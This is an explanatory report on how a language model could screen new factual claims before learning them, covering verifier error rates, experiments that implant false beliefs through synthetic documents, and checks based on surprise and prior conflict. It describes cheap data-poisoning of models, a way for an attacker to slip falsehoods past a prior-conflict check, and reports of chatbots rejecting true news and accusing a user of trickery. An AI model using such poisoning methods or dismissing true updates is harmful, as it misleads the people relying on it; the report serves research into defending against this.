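# How an AI model could check new facts before learning them

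## What it means to accept a fact without an answer key

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model gives high probability to the words that come next. The collection ends at a date called the training cutoff, so the model misses later changes. For example, Enrique Lores became chief executive of PayPal on 1 March 2026, but a model whose training data end in February 2026 still has his predecessor, Alex Chriss, in that job. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to let a model learn new facts after its cutoff without losing the ones it has.

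Much of the research in this field deals with forgetting, but a prior question is which statements the model should learn at all. In this report, a claim is a statement of fact that the model might learn. Claims reach a deployed model from users, web pages and other programs, and some are false. For most new claims, nobody supplies the ground truth, which is the correct answer, known independently of the model and of whoever makes the claim.

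### Three routes for a new fact

In further training, developers run new text through the model and slightly adjust its weights to make that text more probable. Models learn facts this way less readily than one might expect. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three fairly old models of about 7 billion weights on questions about events of 2024, which happened after the models were trained. One of them, Mistral-7B, picked the right answer from four options 27.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. Further training on Wikipedia's accounts of the events raised its accuracy to 32.0%, while placing relevant passages before the question raised it to 65.4%. Training on questions together with their answers did best, at 81.3%, but that method requires an answer key.

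A model trained on a new fact may not be able to use it later. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a small model on twenty invented facts, one after another. When they trained each fact as the same repeated sentence, the finished model answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen. With 24 varied examples per fact (rewordings, questions, consequences), it answered 46%. The untrained model, given the fact in its prompt, reached 91%, though on more lenient grading. Another method, model editing, computes a targeted change to the weights for each fact. *Bring Your Own Knowledge*, a survey by Wang, Stoll and colleagues (2025), rated editing as precise but unsuited to large volumes. The judgement about volume is now out of date. In *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), an editor named StableEdit still worked after 500,000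 edits, while several earlier editors had dropped to near zero on one model in runs of about 20,000.

A system can also store a fact in memory without changing the model's weights. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps, often keep written notes. The system condenses an exchange into a short note, saves it, and adds it back to the prompt when it looks relevant. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes how these notes affect the agent's actions, which in turn affect later notes, so one bad entry can spoil many later steps. Condensing the exchange can introduce the error. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a note saying that a user moved to Boston because of a new job, when the conversation may well have established the move and the job but not that the job was the reason for the move.

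A model incorporates a claim when the claim becomes a lasting part of it, through either a change to its weights or an entry in permanent memory. Looking up a document to answer a question doesn't count, because the model doesn't keep the fact after the exchange ends. Look-up still works well for recent facts. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's lighter models, answered 23.3% of the open questions correctly from its weights alone. With web search, seven model configurations scored between 85.8% and 95.4%.

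Some errors remain when a model looks facts up. On 8 August 2026 the researchers asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. The model searched once, got 18 results, opened none and wrongly answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. A model that looks facts up must still decide what to accept, and a false document misleads it just as a false training text does, though the mistake does not last as long. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) recommends retrieval for facts that change often or may need to be removed later, and reserving the weights for stable facts in constant use.

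### Why the ground truth is missing

Training offers no help in telling a true claim from a false one, because of what it optimises. For a text made of tokens (words or pieces of words) $x_1, \dots, x_T$, further training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it. The loss is high when the text is improbable and falls as the weights shift to make it likelier. The world appears nowhere in the formula. An article that names Lores pushes up the probability of "Lores", and last year's article pushes up the probability of "Chriss" by exactly the same procedure.

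OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the original training has the same gap, because the documents carry no true-or-false labels and the model gets only positive examples of fluent language. In the research paper behind that post, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) turn the model into a classifier by checking whether the probability it gives a statement exceeds a threshold. They test it on an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors, and prove that the model's rate of producing errors is at least about twice its misclassification rate on this test, less some correction terms that are often small. Both rates can be low where facts follow a pattern, as in spelling, but birthdays follow none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of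 birthdays wrong, even though the proof assumes that the training data contains no false statements. This morning's news is in much the same position as birthdays, with few mentions and often no pattern to infer it from.

True statements agree with one another, which could give them an advantage over scattered mistakes in training, but that advantage may disappear when the mistakes are consistent too. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on small models trained from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The study measured the probability a model gave the correct solution as a share of the total for that solution and every error the problem generator could have produced. A model that copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%. Against random errors, the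 86-million-weight model scored 59.0%, and smaller ones showed no preference. When all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the correct share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, and most of the shortfall from 50% came from the false solutions being slightly shorter. With a different single false rule, the correct solutions were favoured by about 56% to 44%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. These are toy models and problems, but the pattern is discouraging because a rumour that many pages repeat in the same form is more like a consistent rule than a set of random errors.

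A model can't check the newest facts against an encyclopedia or a database of known facts. *Autolearn* (2026), a proposal for models that study on their own, points out that the fresh discoveries that matter most to learn are not yet in any knowledge base, so the model's existing knowledge is the only reference. Collections of recent facts also go out of date quickly. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) notes that one well-known test set of changes in political office covers 2021 to 2023, and that newer models have already seen its answers in training. The paper therefore uses invented events, including typhoons and World Cups, dated 2030 to 2035.

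Other researchers get their answer keys in similar ways. Metales and Grabenheinrich invented fictional people, and Walters and colleagues waited some months and then consulted company filings, drug labels and Wikipedia. Any error rate for a checking method is measured on claims like these, whose answers somebody knew, so applying that rate to today's news is an extrapolation.

### The decision and its two errors

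A verifier, which can be a person, a program or another model, makes an acceptance decision about each claim: incorporate it, reject it, or hold it back. The verifier's false-acceptance rate is the share of false claims it accepts, and its coverage is the share of true claims it accepts. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a verifier that rejects everything has a false-acceptance rate of zero, but the model learns nothing.

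Whether it is worse to accept a false claim or reject a true one depends on what happens to rejected claims. Metales and Grabenheinrich prefer a strict setting because a true claim held back is only delayed, while a falsehood corrupts the model. That holds if someone returns to the held claims, but many memory systems discard what they do not store. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026), which treats admission to memory as an explicit decision, warns that an overly cautious policy can discard information a long task needs later.

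The difficulty of the decision also depends on the claim. Metales and Grabenheinrich separate four kinds:

- A falsehood about something the model knows. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome."
- A falsehood about something the model does not know. "The bakery that opened on Mill Street last week is closed on Mondays", when in fact it opens every day.
- A true new fact. "The bakery that opened on Mill Street last week sells rye bread", when it does.
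- A legitimate update, a true claim that replaces something the model correctly believed before. "Enrique Lores is the chief executive of PayPal."

The Eiffel Tower and PayPal claims both contradict the model's existing beliefs, and neither bakery claim does, so comparing claims with those beliefs does not separate the true ones from the false ones.

An update can also cause problems after the verifier has rightly accepted it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models and then trained them on sentences giving new answers. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to confirm or deny an answer, they tended to confirm both the old one and the new one. The training sentences never included a statement that the old answer was no longer correct, and real news reports seldom include one either.

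### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 claims arrive and 300 of them are false. A verifier with a false-acceptance rate of 5% and a coverage of 60% accepts 15 of the 300 false claims and 420 of the 700 true ones. The model learns 435 claims, of which 15, or 3.4%, are false, and it misses 280 true ones.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of false claims in the stream, $f$ the false-acceptance rate and $c$ the coverage, the false share of what the model learns is

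$$\frac{\pi f}{\pi f + (1-\pi)c}.$$

Keep the same verifier and change only the stream:

| False claims per 1,000 | Falsehoods let in | Truths let in | False share of what the model learns | Truths missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 540 | 0.9% | 360 |
| 300 | 15 | 420 | 3.4% | 280 |
| 500 | 25 | 300 | 7.7% | 200 |
| 700 | 35 | 180 | 16.3% | 120 |
| 900 | 45 | 60 | 42.9% | 40 |

The verifier divides the odds that a claim is false by $c/f$, here 12, in both the top and bottom rows, but those odds start out 81 times higher in the bottom row. Once false claims make up more than about 92% of the stream, most of what the model learns is false. A verifier that works well on a newswire may therefore work badly on an open comment box.

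The ratio also doesn't show how many truths a verifier misses. A far stricter verifier that accepts 1% of falsehoods and 12% of truths has the same ratio of 12, and with 300 false claims, 3.4% of what it accepts is again false. But it accepts only 84 truths and misses 616. A laxer verifier that accepts 10% of falsehoods and 95% of truths lets in 30 falsehoods and misses just 35 truths, so 4.3% of what it accepts is false. Many people would accept more falsehoods in order to miss fewer truths about restaurant opening hours, but not about drug doses.

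The rates in the example are close to measured ones. Metales and Grabenheinrich had phi4, a 14-billion-weight model from Microsoft, judge a stream of true and false claims, with a supporting source available for half of them. Pooling their figures gives a false-acceptance rate of about 3% and a coverage of about 43%. For their mixture of claims, the formula predicts about 25 falsehoods per 1,000 learned claims, and they counted 23. However, the pooled coverage doesn't match the coverage for any one kind of claim. Phi4 accepted 99% of true new facts that came with a source and none of those that came without. It accepted 30% of legitimate updates with a source, even though it was told that the source was correct.

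Liu and Zhao found verifiers with the opposite problem, which accepted too much. They tested 391 notes that agents had actually written to memory, of which the earlier conversation supported 313. (A supported note can still be false, since the user may have been wrong.) With a Qwen model as verifier, every checking method they tried accepted about 90% of the supported notes and between 77% and 85% of the 78 unsupported ones. Verification reduced the share of unsupported notes only slightly, from 20% of those the agents proposed to 17% to 19% of those that went into memory.

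## What training on a false statement does to a model

How much harm a falsehood does after getting past a verifier depends on whether the model treats it as knowledge or as a doubtful statement that its other knowledge can correct. Several groups have tested this by deliberately training models on false statements. In most of their experiments, the model came to treat the falsehood as knowledge, and asking it afterwards to reconsider seldom helped. Checking a statement after training is therefore a poor substitute for checking it before.

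### How firmly a model holds an implanted falsehood

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught 24 false claims, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For each claim, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A second language model used the description to write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, in formats such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained an adapter on the result. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. They call the method synthetic document finetuning.

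The claims varied in plausibility. Some concerned events after the training cutoff, so the model had learned nothing that contradicted them. Others misreported slightly older news, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022, or got a technical matter wrong, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane. A final group, which the researchers called egregious, included an inverse cube law of gravity and the advice to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

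For comparison, they also tried to instil each claim with AlphaEdit, a model editing method, and with the best of 20 prompts that Claude had written to be as convincing as possible.

A model can repeat a sentence without using it for anything, so the researchers tested both behaviour and internal activity to measure what they call belief depth. Some tests gave the model a task where the claim mattered but wasn't mentioned, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. In other tests, they challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, or by having Claude argue against the claim over four turns. They also used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity and predict whether it represents a statement as true.

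AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest. The prompted model applied the claim in its code and estimates but tended to drop it under pressure. The models trained on documents applied the claims and defended them, except for some of the egregious ones. Extra thinking time made no consistent difference. Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason at length before answering, switched positions partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. One trace included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still ended with 450°F.

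Slocum and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained probes on a smaller Llama model to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed all the post-cutoff claims and three of the five about slightly older news. The untrained model often already favoured the false post-cutoff claims, because the researchers had made them by denying real events that were surprising. This gave those claims an advantage, but false news often has the same advantage.

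Models hold falsehoods about well-known matters less firmly. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet named it as the error when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a related weakness in models trained on documents that present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The models described reward hacking favourably. But when later training taught them to do it, they still became misaligned in much broader ways, the usual result that the documents should have prevented. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can predictably add new associations but do not easily override old ones, at least at the scales they tested.

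### Why a warning label does not help

Attaching a note to a doubtful claim, saying that it is false or unconfirmed, may not stop a model from learning to believe it. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they listed which parts were untrue. Both notices weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the rest. The model could understand the notices, since it pointed to the disclaimer and said no when the researchers asked whether such documents were trustworthy.

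The loss formula suggests a reason, since training raises the probability of every token in the document, including the sentences that assert the claim as well as the notice above them. Nothing in the procedure makes the model treat the notice as a verdict on those sentences. The exception for egregious claims probably comes from what the model knew beforehand. The probability it gave the false answer before training predicted fairly well how successful the implanting would be, accounting for around 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. When that probability is very low, the documents have to overcome a great deal of earlier learning, and a notice may be enough to make them fail. Slocum and colleagues leave open whether the model doesn't assess documents during training or assesses them and absorbs the content anyway.

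The exception may also be narrower than it looks. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that said the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and warned repeatedly that the story was false. The models then answered a broad set of questions as if he had won. *Negation Neglect* reports that Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a far larger model than Llama 70B, had an average belief rate across a set of invented claims of 2.5% before training on such documents and 88.6% after. The same models identified the claims as false when given the documents in a prompt. A label may therefore work on a note in an agent's memory, which the model rereads each time, but fail on text used for training.

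In a few small experiments by gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, flatly denying a claim did little to lower the model's belief in it, but attributing the text to a known fiction writer or quoting a credible expert who rejected the claim lowered belief significantly. Slocum and colleagues fully stopped a claim from being implanted only when they trained the model on chats that each opened with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's first message) telling it to pretend that the claim was true. Documents that cited famous institutions implanted a claim about as well as documents that cited invented institutions or none.

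### How a new fact spreads into other answers

Concern about side effects goes back at least to Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model of the time, a large set of factual questions, each in ten differently worded prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. Then they trained the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them it began to get other things wrong. When the training set contained only unknown facts, the model's accuracy on questions it had reliably answered before fell from 95.6% after about 5 to 10 passes, when a careful developer would have stopped, to 55.8% after 50. All the training answers were correct, so the harm came from the facts being new to the model.

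That result described one kind of training, on short questions and answers, and stopping early largely avoided the harm. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two findings from later research into the cause. When a model can't answer a question, it tends to imitate the answers to unfamiliar questions from its training. The words of a newly learned answer also become more probable, even where they are irrelevant.

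Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied this second effect at Google DeepMind. They wrote 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain truths through falsehoods to scrambled words, each containing one of 12 keywords such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "electrician". They trained a model on one text at a time, slipped in among its ordinary training examples, and then had it complete unrelated sentences on the same theme. After learning a text that tied the colour vermilion to the feeling of joy, the model also offered vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Their score for this spread is

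$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\frac{p_{\text{after}}(k \mid c)}{p_{\text{before}}(k \mid c)}\right],$$

where $k$ is the keyword and $c$ runs over the unrelated sentence openings. A score of 1 means no spread.

The best predictor of the score was the probability the model gave the keyword at that point in the text before training. The keyword spread if this probability was below about one in a thousand, and hardly spread otherwise. The pattern held for three families of models and appeared after only three exposures to a text. It was much weaker when the model read the text in its prompt instead of training on it. Sun and colleagues don't know the mechanism. In PaLM 2, the keyword spread more as the model memorised the text, but in Llama and Gemma, spread and memorisation did not increase together.

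A surprising word can spread into unrelated answers whether or not the statement that introduced it is true. A model that still names Alex Chriss as the head of PayPal presumably gives "Enrique Lores" a low probability there, so training on the correct announcement could make his name turn up in answers about other companies. Sun and colleagues offer two remedies. One rewrites the text so that intermediate explanations lead up to the surprising word, which cut the spread by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other models. The other discards the largest 8% of the weight changes, which cut the spread by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, and the model still memorised the text. Both limit the side effects of learning a statement, but the model still learns the statement even if it is false.

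### What contradictions do to unrelated facts

*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) reports much heavier damage from claims that contradict what a model has learned. The team trained GPT-2-small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, on 2,000 simple facts, such as an actress's mother tongue. After further training on 1,000 new facts that contradicted nothing, the model still got about 93% of the original 2,000 right. The team then trained it on statements that contradicted some of the added facts and tested it again on the original 2,000, which were unrelated to the contradictions. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of those unrelated facts the model still got right, and the second is the share of contradicting facts it learned.

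| Method | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10.7% / 100% | 23.8% / 99.8% | 18.2% / 99.1% |
| Changing only the 8,000 neurons most relevant to the new facts | 59.6% / 98.8% | 54.2% / 96.9% | 19.9% / 99.6% |
| ROME (model editing) | 89.1% / 24.0% | 43.1% / 30.0% | 15.2% / 16.0% |
| MEMIT (model editing) | 96.2% / 0% | 97.6% / 0.4% | 60.5% / 19.8% |

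After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 contradictions, the model kept about a fifth as many unrelated facts as it did after 1,000 harmless additions. With the methods that best protected the old facts, the model kept them largely because it failed to learn the new ones.

Contradiction may not account for all of the damage. In ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model until it learned the new statements, which took twice as many passes for contradictions as for harmless additions. The runs with 10 and 100 statements had no matching runs with harmless additions, so part of the loss may come from repeatedly training a small model on a few bare sentences. But adapters showed the same contrast when trained with the same settings for both kinds of fact, so the extra passes can't fully explain it.

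Clemente and colleagues saw the same tendency in GPT-2-XL and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. Those are still small, old models, and evidence from newer ones points to milder effects. Slocum and colleagues taught a 70-billion-weight model claims that contradicted its training, with web pages mixed in. It could still write code and debate, though that doesn't show how many facts it lost. StableEdit, the editor that kept working through 500,000 edits, belongs to a family of methods usually used to overwrite existing facts. The models that Davidson and colleagues updated tended to confirm the old answer along with the new one, so they had evidently kept the old one. The loss of four fifths is probably specific to small models and harsh training. It is more plausible that contradictions generally do more damage than additions, and if so, legitimate updates do this damage too. A false contradiction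 also leaves the model with a wrong belief.

### Do accurate documents outvote false ones?

A sceptic could reply that nobody trains a model on 40,000 documents about a single falsehood by accident. Real collections are large and mostly accurate, and a few false pages should drown among the true ones. The mathematics of the loss supports this up to a point. Suppose $n_T$ documents complete a sentence with the true answer and $n_F$ with a false one. If $p$ is the probability the model gives the true answer, the part of the loss that depends on it is

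$$-\,n_T \log p \;-\; n_F \log (1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = n_T/(n_T+n_F)$. With 100,000 pages that put the Eiffel Tower in Paris and ten that put it in Rome, Rome ends up with a probability of about 0.01%.

The experiments agree, for subjects like the Eiffel Tower. In *Believe It or Not*, false beliefs typically emerged somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the egregious claims benefited from more. They also needed variety. When the researchers trained on 2,000 distinct documents over and over instead of 40,000 different ones, belief in one egregious claim, about a habit of programmers, fell from 80% to 50%. A stray page has little chance against that kind of resistance. (It is no protection against somebody who plants falsehoods deliberately, since generating 40,000 documents cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model.)

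But only documents about the same question count as votes. Half the documents in those experiments were ordinary web pages, yet the model still learned the false baking advice, presumably because hardly any of those pages mentioned oven temperatures for cakes. Sun and colleagues got their keywords to spread with one odd text in every 160 training examples. The order of the documents also matters. The formula assumes that the model trains on all the documents together, but a model that keeps learning trains on the old ones first, and often they aren't included again with the new ones. Llama's original training presumably included plenty of correct cake recipes, but the later documents still overrode them.

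A new or rare subject may have no majority of accurate pages. If the only page about the bakery on Mill Street wrongly says that it closes on Mondays, then $n_T$ is zero and the formula gives the false answer a probability of 1, even if the training data includes a billion accurate pages on other subjects.

When a fact really changes, most pages about it still give the old version. If 5,000 older pages name Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive and 50 new ones name Enrique Lores, a model trained on all of them together gives Lores a probability of about 1%. Developers can give the new pages more weight, but then they have to decide which new pages should get it.

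## Why newness and contradiction do not show that a claim is false

One way to decide which new pages deserve extra weight is to use the probabilities that the model already assigns to text. Two measurements can be made this way with little extra computation. Surprise is how improbable a text is under the model, and prior conflict is how far a claim departs from the model's beliefs before it began learning from the stream of new pages. Both help to find claims that need attention. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* mainly examines whether either can also tell true claims from false ones. In it, Metales and Grabenheinrich fed small models a stream of true and false claims and switched different checks on and off.

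### What surprise measures

Surprise is the training loss averaged over tokens. For a claim made of a prompt $x$ ("The chief executive of PayPal is") and an answer $y$ ("Enrique Lores"), it is

$$s_\theta(x, y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's current weights and $n$ for the number of tokens in the answer. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A surprise of 1 nat per token means that the model gave each token of the answer a probability of about 37% on average, and a surprise of 5 means about 0.7%.

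Researchers first used surprise to reduce forgetting. In *SuRe*, Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) had a model save the most surprising examples from each task and mix them into its later training, on the theory that a model most easily forgets the examples it predicts badly. Over a series of 15 language tasks, with a store of 300 examples, final accuracy was 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points higher than with randomly saved examples under the same conditions. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) uses a related quantity, the size of the weight change that an input calls for, to decide what goes into a model's long-term memory. One of the systems in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) has both a novelty gate and a surprise score. None of these methods needed to check whether the text was true, and the tasks in *SuRe*, for example, came with correct labels.

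A model can assign a text low probability because the text is false, new or odd. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found conditions under which every model they tested gave impossible sentences, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake", a higher probability than merely unlikely ones, such as the same sentence ending in "the explorer". *Autolearn* measured nearly identical surprise for passages with new information and passages with corrupted information, so surprise is also a poor way to tell new facts from falsehoods.

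### A stream with known falsehoods

Metales and Grabenheinrich used three open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have between 1.5 and about 3 billion weights. They kept the original weights fixed and trained an adapter. Most of their results come from the smallest model.

The researchers invented 120 people, each with a birthplace, profession, language, instrument and sport, to get true facts that no model could know. They put 400 of these 600 facts into the stream unchanged and gave the other 200 wrong values, to serve as falsehoods about things the model did not know. The falsehoods about known facts came from CounterFact, a collection of real facts paired with false alternatives, and the researchers used only facts that the model already got right. In later runs they added 100 legitimate updates by taking other known facts and declaring the false alternative true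 in the world of the experiment.

In the main setting, the stream contained 400 true new facts and 171 falsehoods. The model read it in chunks of 16 claims and saw each claim twice. After training, a falsehood about a known fact counted as absorbed if the model ranked it above the truth. A falsehood about an invented person counted if the model ranked it first among the 12 to 18 possible values, which would happen about 6% of the time by chance. A separate measure, falsehoods per 1,000 learned claims, counts the falsehoods used in training, whether or not the model absorbed them.

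The learner that relied on surprise alone trained on every claim whose surprise exceeded 1 nat per token. It absorbed 99% to 100% of the falsehoods about known facts, whatever the share of falsehoods in the stream, and 68% to 86% of those about invented people. When the researchers let the model answer freely, it stated 98% of the falsehoods about known facts, but when they reworded the question, it repeated at most 37%.

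A learner that picked the same number of claims at random did nearly as badly, so most of the damage in these figures came from having no check on truth, not from using surprise. Falsehoods made up 254 of every 1,000 claims that the surprise-driven learner trained on and 257 for the random one, both matching their share of the stream. Surprise therefore did not favor falsehoods in general, but it did make falsehoods about known facts certain to be picked, since a model that puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris always finds "Rome" improbable. The surprise-driven learner absorbed 99.5% of these and the random one 88.9%.

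### What prior conflict adds

High surprise does not show whether the model has a contrary belief or no belief. Prior conflict tries to separate the two by comparing the claim with the model's own answer:

$$g(x, y) = s_{\theta_0}(x, y) - s_{\theta_0}(x, \hat{y}).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original weights, before any learning from the stream, and $\hat{y}$ is the original model's answer to the prompt. Suppose the model has a surprise of 0.1 for "Paris" and 8 for "Rome". The gap for the Eiffel Tower claim is then 7.9. For the bakery on Mill Street, the model's own guess at the closing day is also fairly improbable, so the gap is small whichever day the claim names. Metales and Grabenheinrich held back every claim with a gap of 6 or more. At a gap of 6, the model gives each token of the claim about 400 times less probability, on average, than each token of its own answer.

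The gap has to be computed with the model's original weights. In a pilot, the researchers used the weights from partway through the stream instead, and the check held back 46% of the true claims because the model had become overconfident about patterns it had just learned.

They used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the gap separates falsehoods from truths. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen falsehood has a larger gap than a randomly chosen truth. A value of 1 means that every falsehood has a larger gap than every truth, and 0.5 is no better than chance. How many falsehoods the check catches, and how many truths it holds back, depends on the threshold, so an AUC of 0.83 doesn't mean that the check is right 83% of the time.

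The AUC for separating falsehoods about known facts from true new facts was 0.83, 0.82 and 0.78 in the three models. At the threshold of 6, the check held back 71% to 81% of these falsehoods and 27% to 33% of the true new facts. Lowering the threshold to 4 caught over 90% of the falsehoods but held back 42% to 50% of the true new facts. Some of the true facts had large gaps only because of their wording. For example, the prompt "The profession of X is" leads the model to predict "a", so the correct answer "nurse" looks like a contradiction. With no other safeguard, the check still reduced the share of known-fact falsehoods that the model absorbed from nearly all to 24%.

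The check did not help with falsehoods about invented people (AUC 0.49 to 0.50), because the model had no beliefs about those people for the falsehoods to contradict. It also failed to separate falsehoods about known facts from legitimate updates (AUC 0.53), holding back 77% of the falsehoods and 75% of the updates.

That last result was almost inevitable, because the updates and the falsehoods came from the same collection and differed only in which ones the researchers had declared true. Real updates may be somewhat easier to recognise, because the new head of a company is often a known executive and a planted falsehood may be absurd. But a falsehood that named another known executive would look just as plausible.

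Even the separation of falsehoods about known facts from true new facts may reflect the model's familiarity with the subject rather than contradiction. Metales and Grabenheinrich tested a signal that doesn't use the claim, the original model's confidence in the first token of its own answer, and got AUCs of 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. High confidence mostly indicates that the subject is familiar. In this stream, every falsehood about a known fact concerned a real subject and every true new fact concerned an invented person, so familiarity indicated falsehood. News contains many true claims about familiar subjects, so the separation would presumably be weaker there.

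Deployed chatbots have made the corresponding mistake with real updates. In January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days after the raid, when it searched the web, and attributes the first failure to the decision not to search. According to dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024, refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused the researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery, but changed its answer once it had live information. In both cases the model rejected a true claim based on older information that could not show whether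 the claim was true.

If the original training taught the model something false, the check protects the error because the correction contradicts what the model learned. An attacker who can run the original model can also get around the check by computing the gap and submitting only falsehoods that score below 6. Only 23% of the known-fact falsehoods scored that low, but 11.5% of those got past both the check and the better of two language-model judges, compared with 2.6% of unscreened falsehoods.

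The gap is still useful for sorting claims. Running the check before the judge cut the number of claims the judge had to examine from about 661 to 374 per run. Somebody still has to review the claims the check holds back, though, and the researchers did not measure how much work that takes.

### Judges that reject too much

The verifier here is a language model, called a judge, that reads the claim, along with a source sentence when there is one, and answers true or false. The first experiments used a simulated judge that was right between 60% and 90% of the time. The model being trained learned nearly every falsehood the judge approved and very few others.

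Unlike the simulated judge, real judges were not equally likely to err in either direction. With a source available for half of the invented people, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash approved about 2 of roughly 170 falsehoods in each run but rejected about 198 of roughly 390 true claims, almost exactly the ones without a source. As a result, the model learned 51% of the new facts, compared with 86% when the verifier was perfect.

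Two judges that ran on the researchers' own computer, phi4 and the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2, behaved similarly:

| Kind of claim | Accepted by phi4 | Accepted by Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Falsehood about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |
| True new fact, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True new fact, no source | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate update, with a source | 30% | 40% |
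| Legitimate update, no source | 4% | 1% |

It is hard to fault a judge for rejecting true new facts that had no source. The judge couldn't tell "this invented person plays the cello" from the same sentence with the wrong instrument, and it had been told to be a strict fact-checker. But a judge does make an error when it rejects an update from a source that its instructions describe as reliable.

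Other work suggests that this second error depends heavily on the judge. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to grade answers against a correct reference answer, then against a wrong one. A judge following its instructions should mark an answer correct whenever it matches the reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while the newer GPT-5's fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but a version that reasons at length before answering fell only to 85.2%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step, however, made the problem with random replacements worse on three of the four question sets. The judges in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* had to answer in one word without reasoning first, so stronger judges that can reason first would probably accept more sourced updates.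 Lee and colleagues also found that judges deferred to the reference more readily on facts that change quickly, which is encouraging for news.

A judge that accepts new facts easily may also be easy to mislead. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave models correct evidence for true claims they had wrongly rejected, all about events after the models' training cutoffs. Phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still gave the wrong verdict about three quarters of the time, while Llama3-8B did so less than 3% of the time. But in a separate test on older claims, Llama3-8B abandoned about 70% of the verdicts it had got right by itself when it was shown misleading evidence. The 70-billion-weight model in the same family was much better at balancing openness to correct evidence with resistance to misleading evidence.

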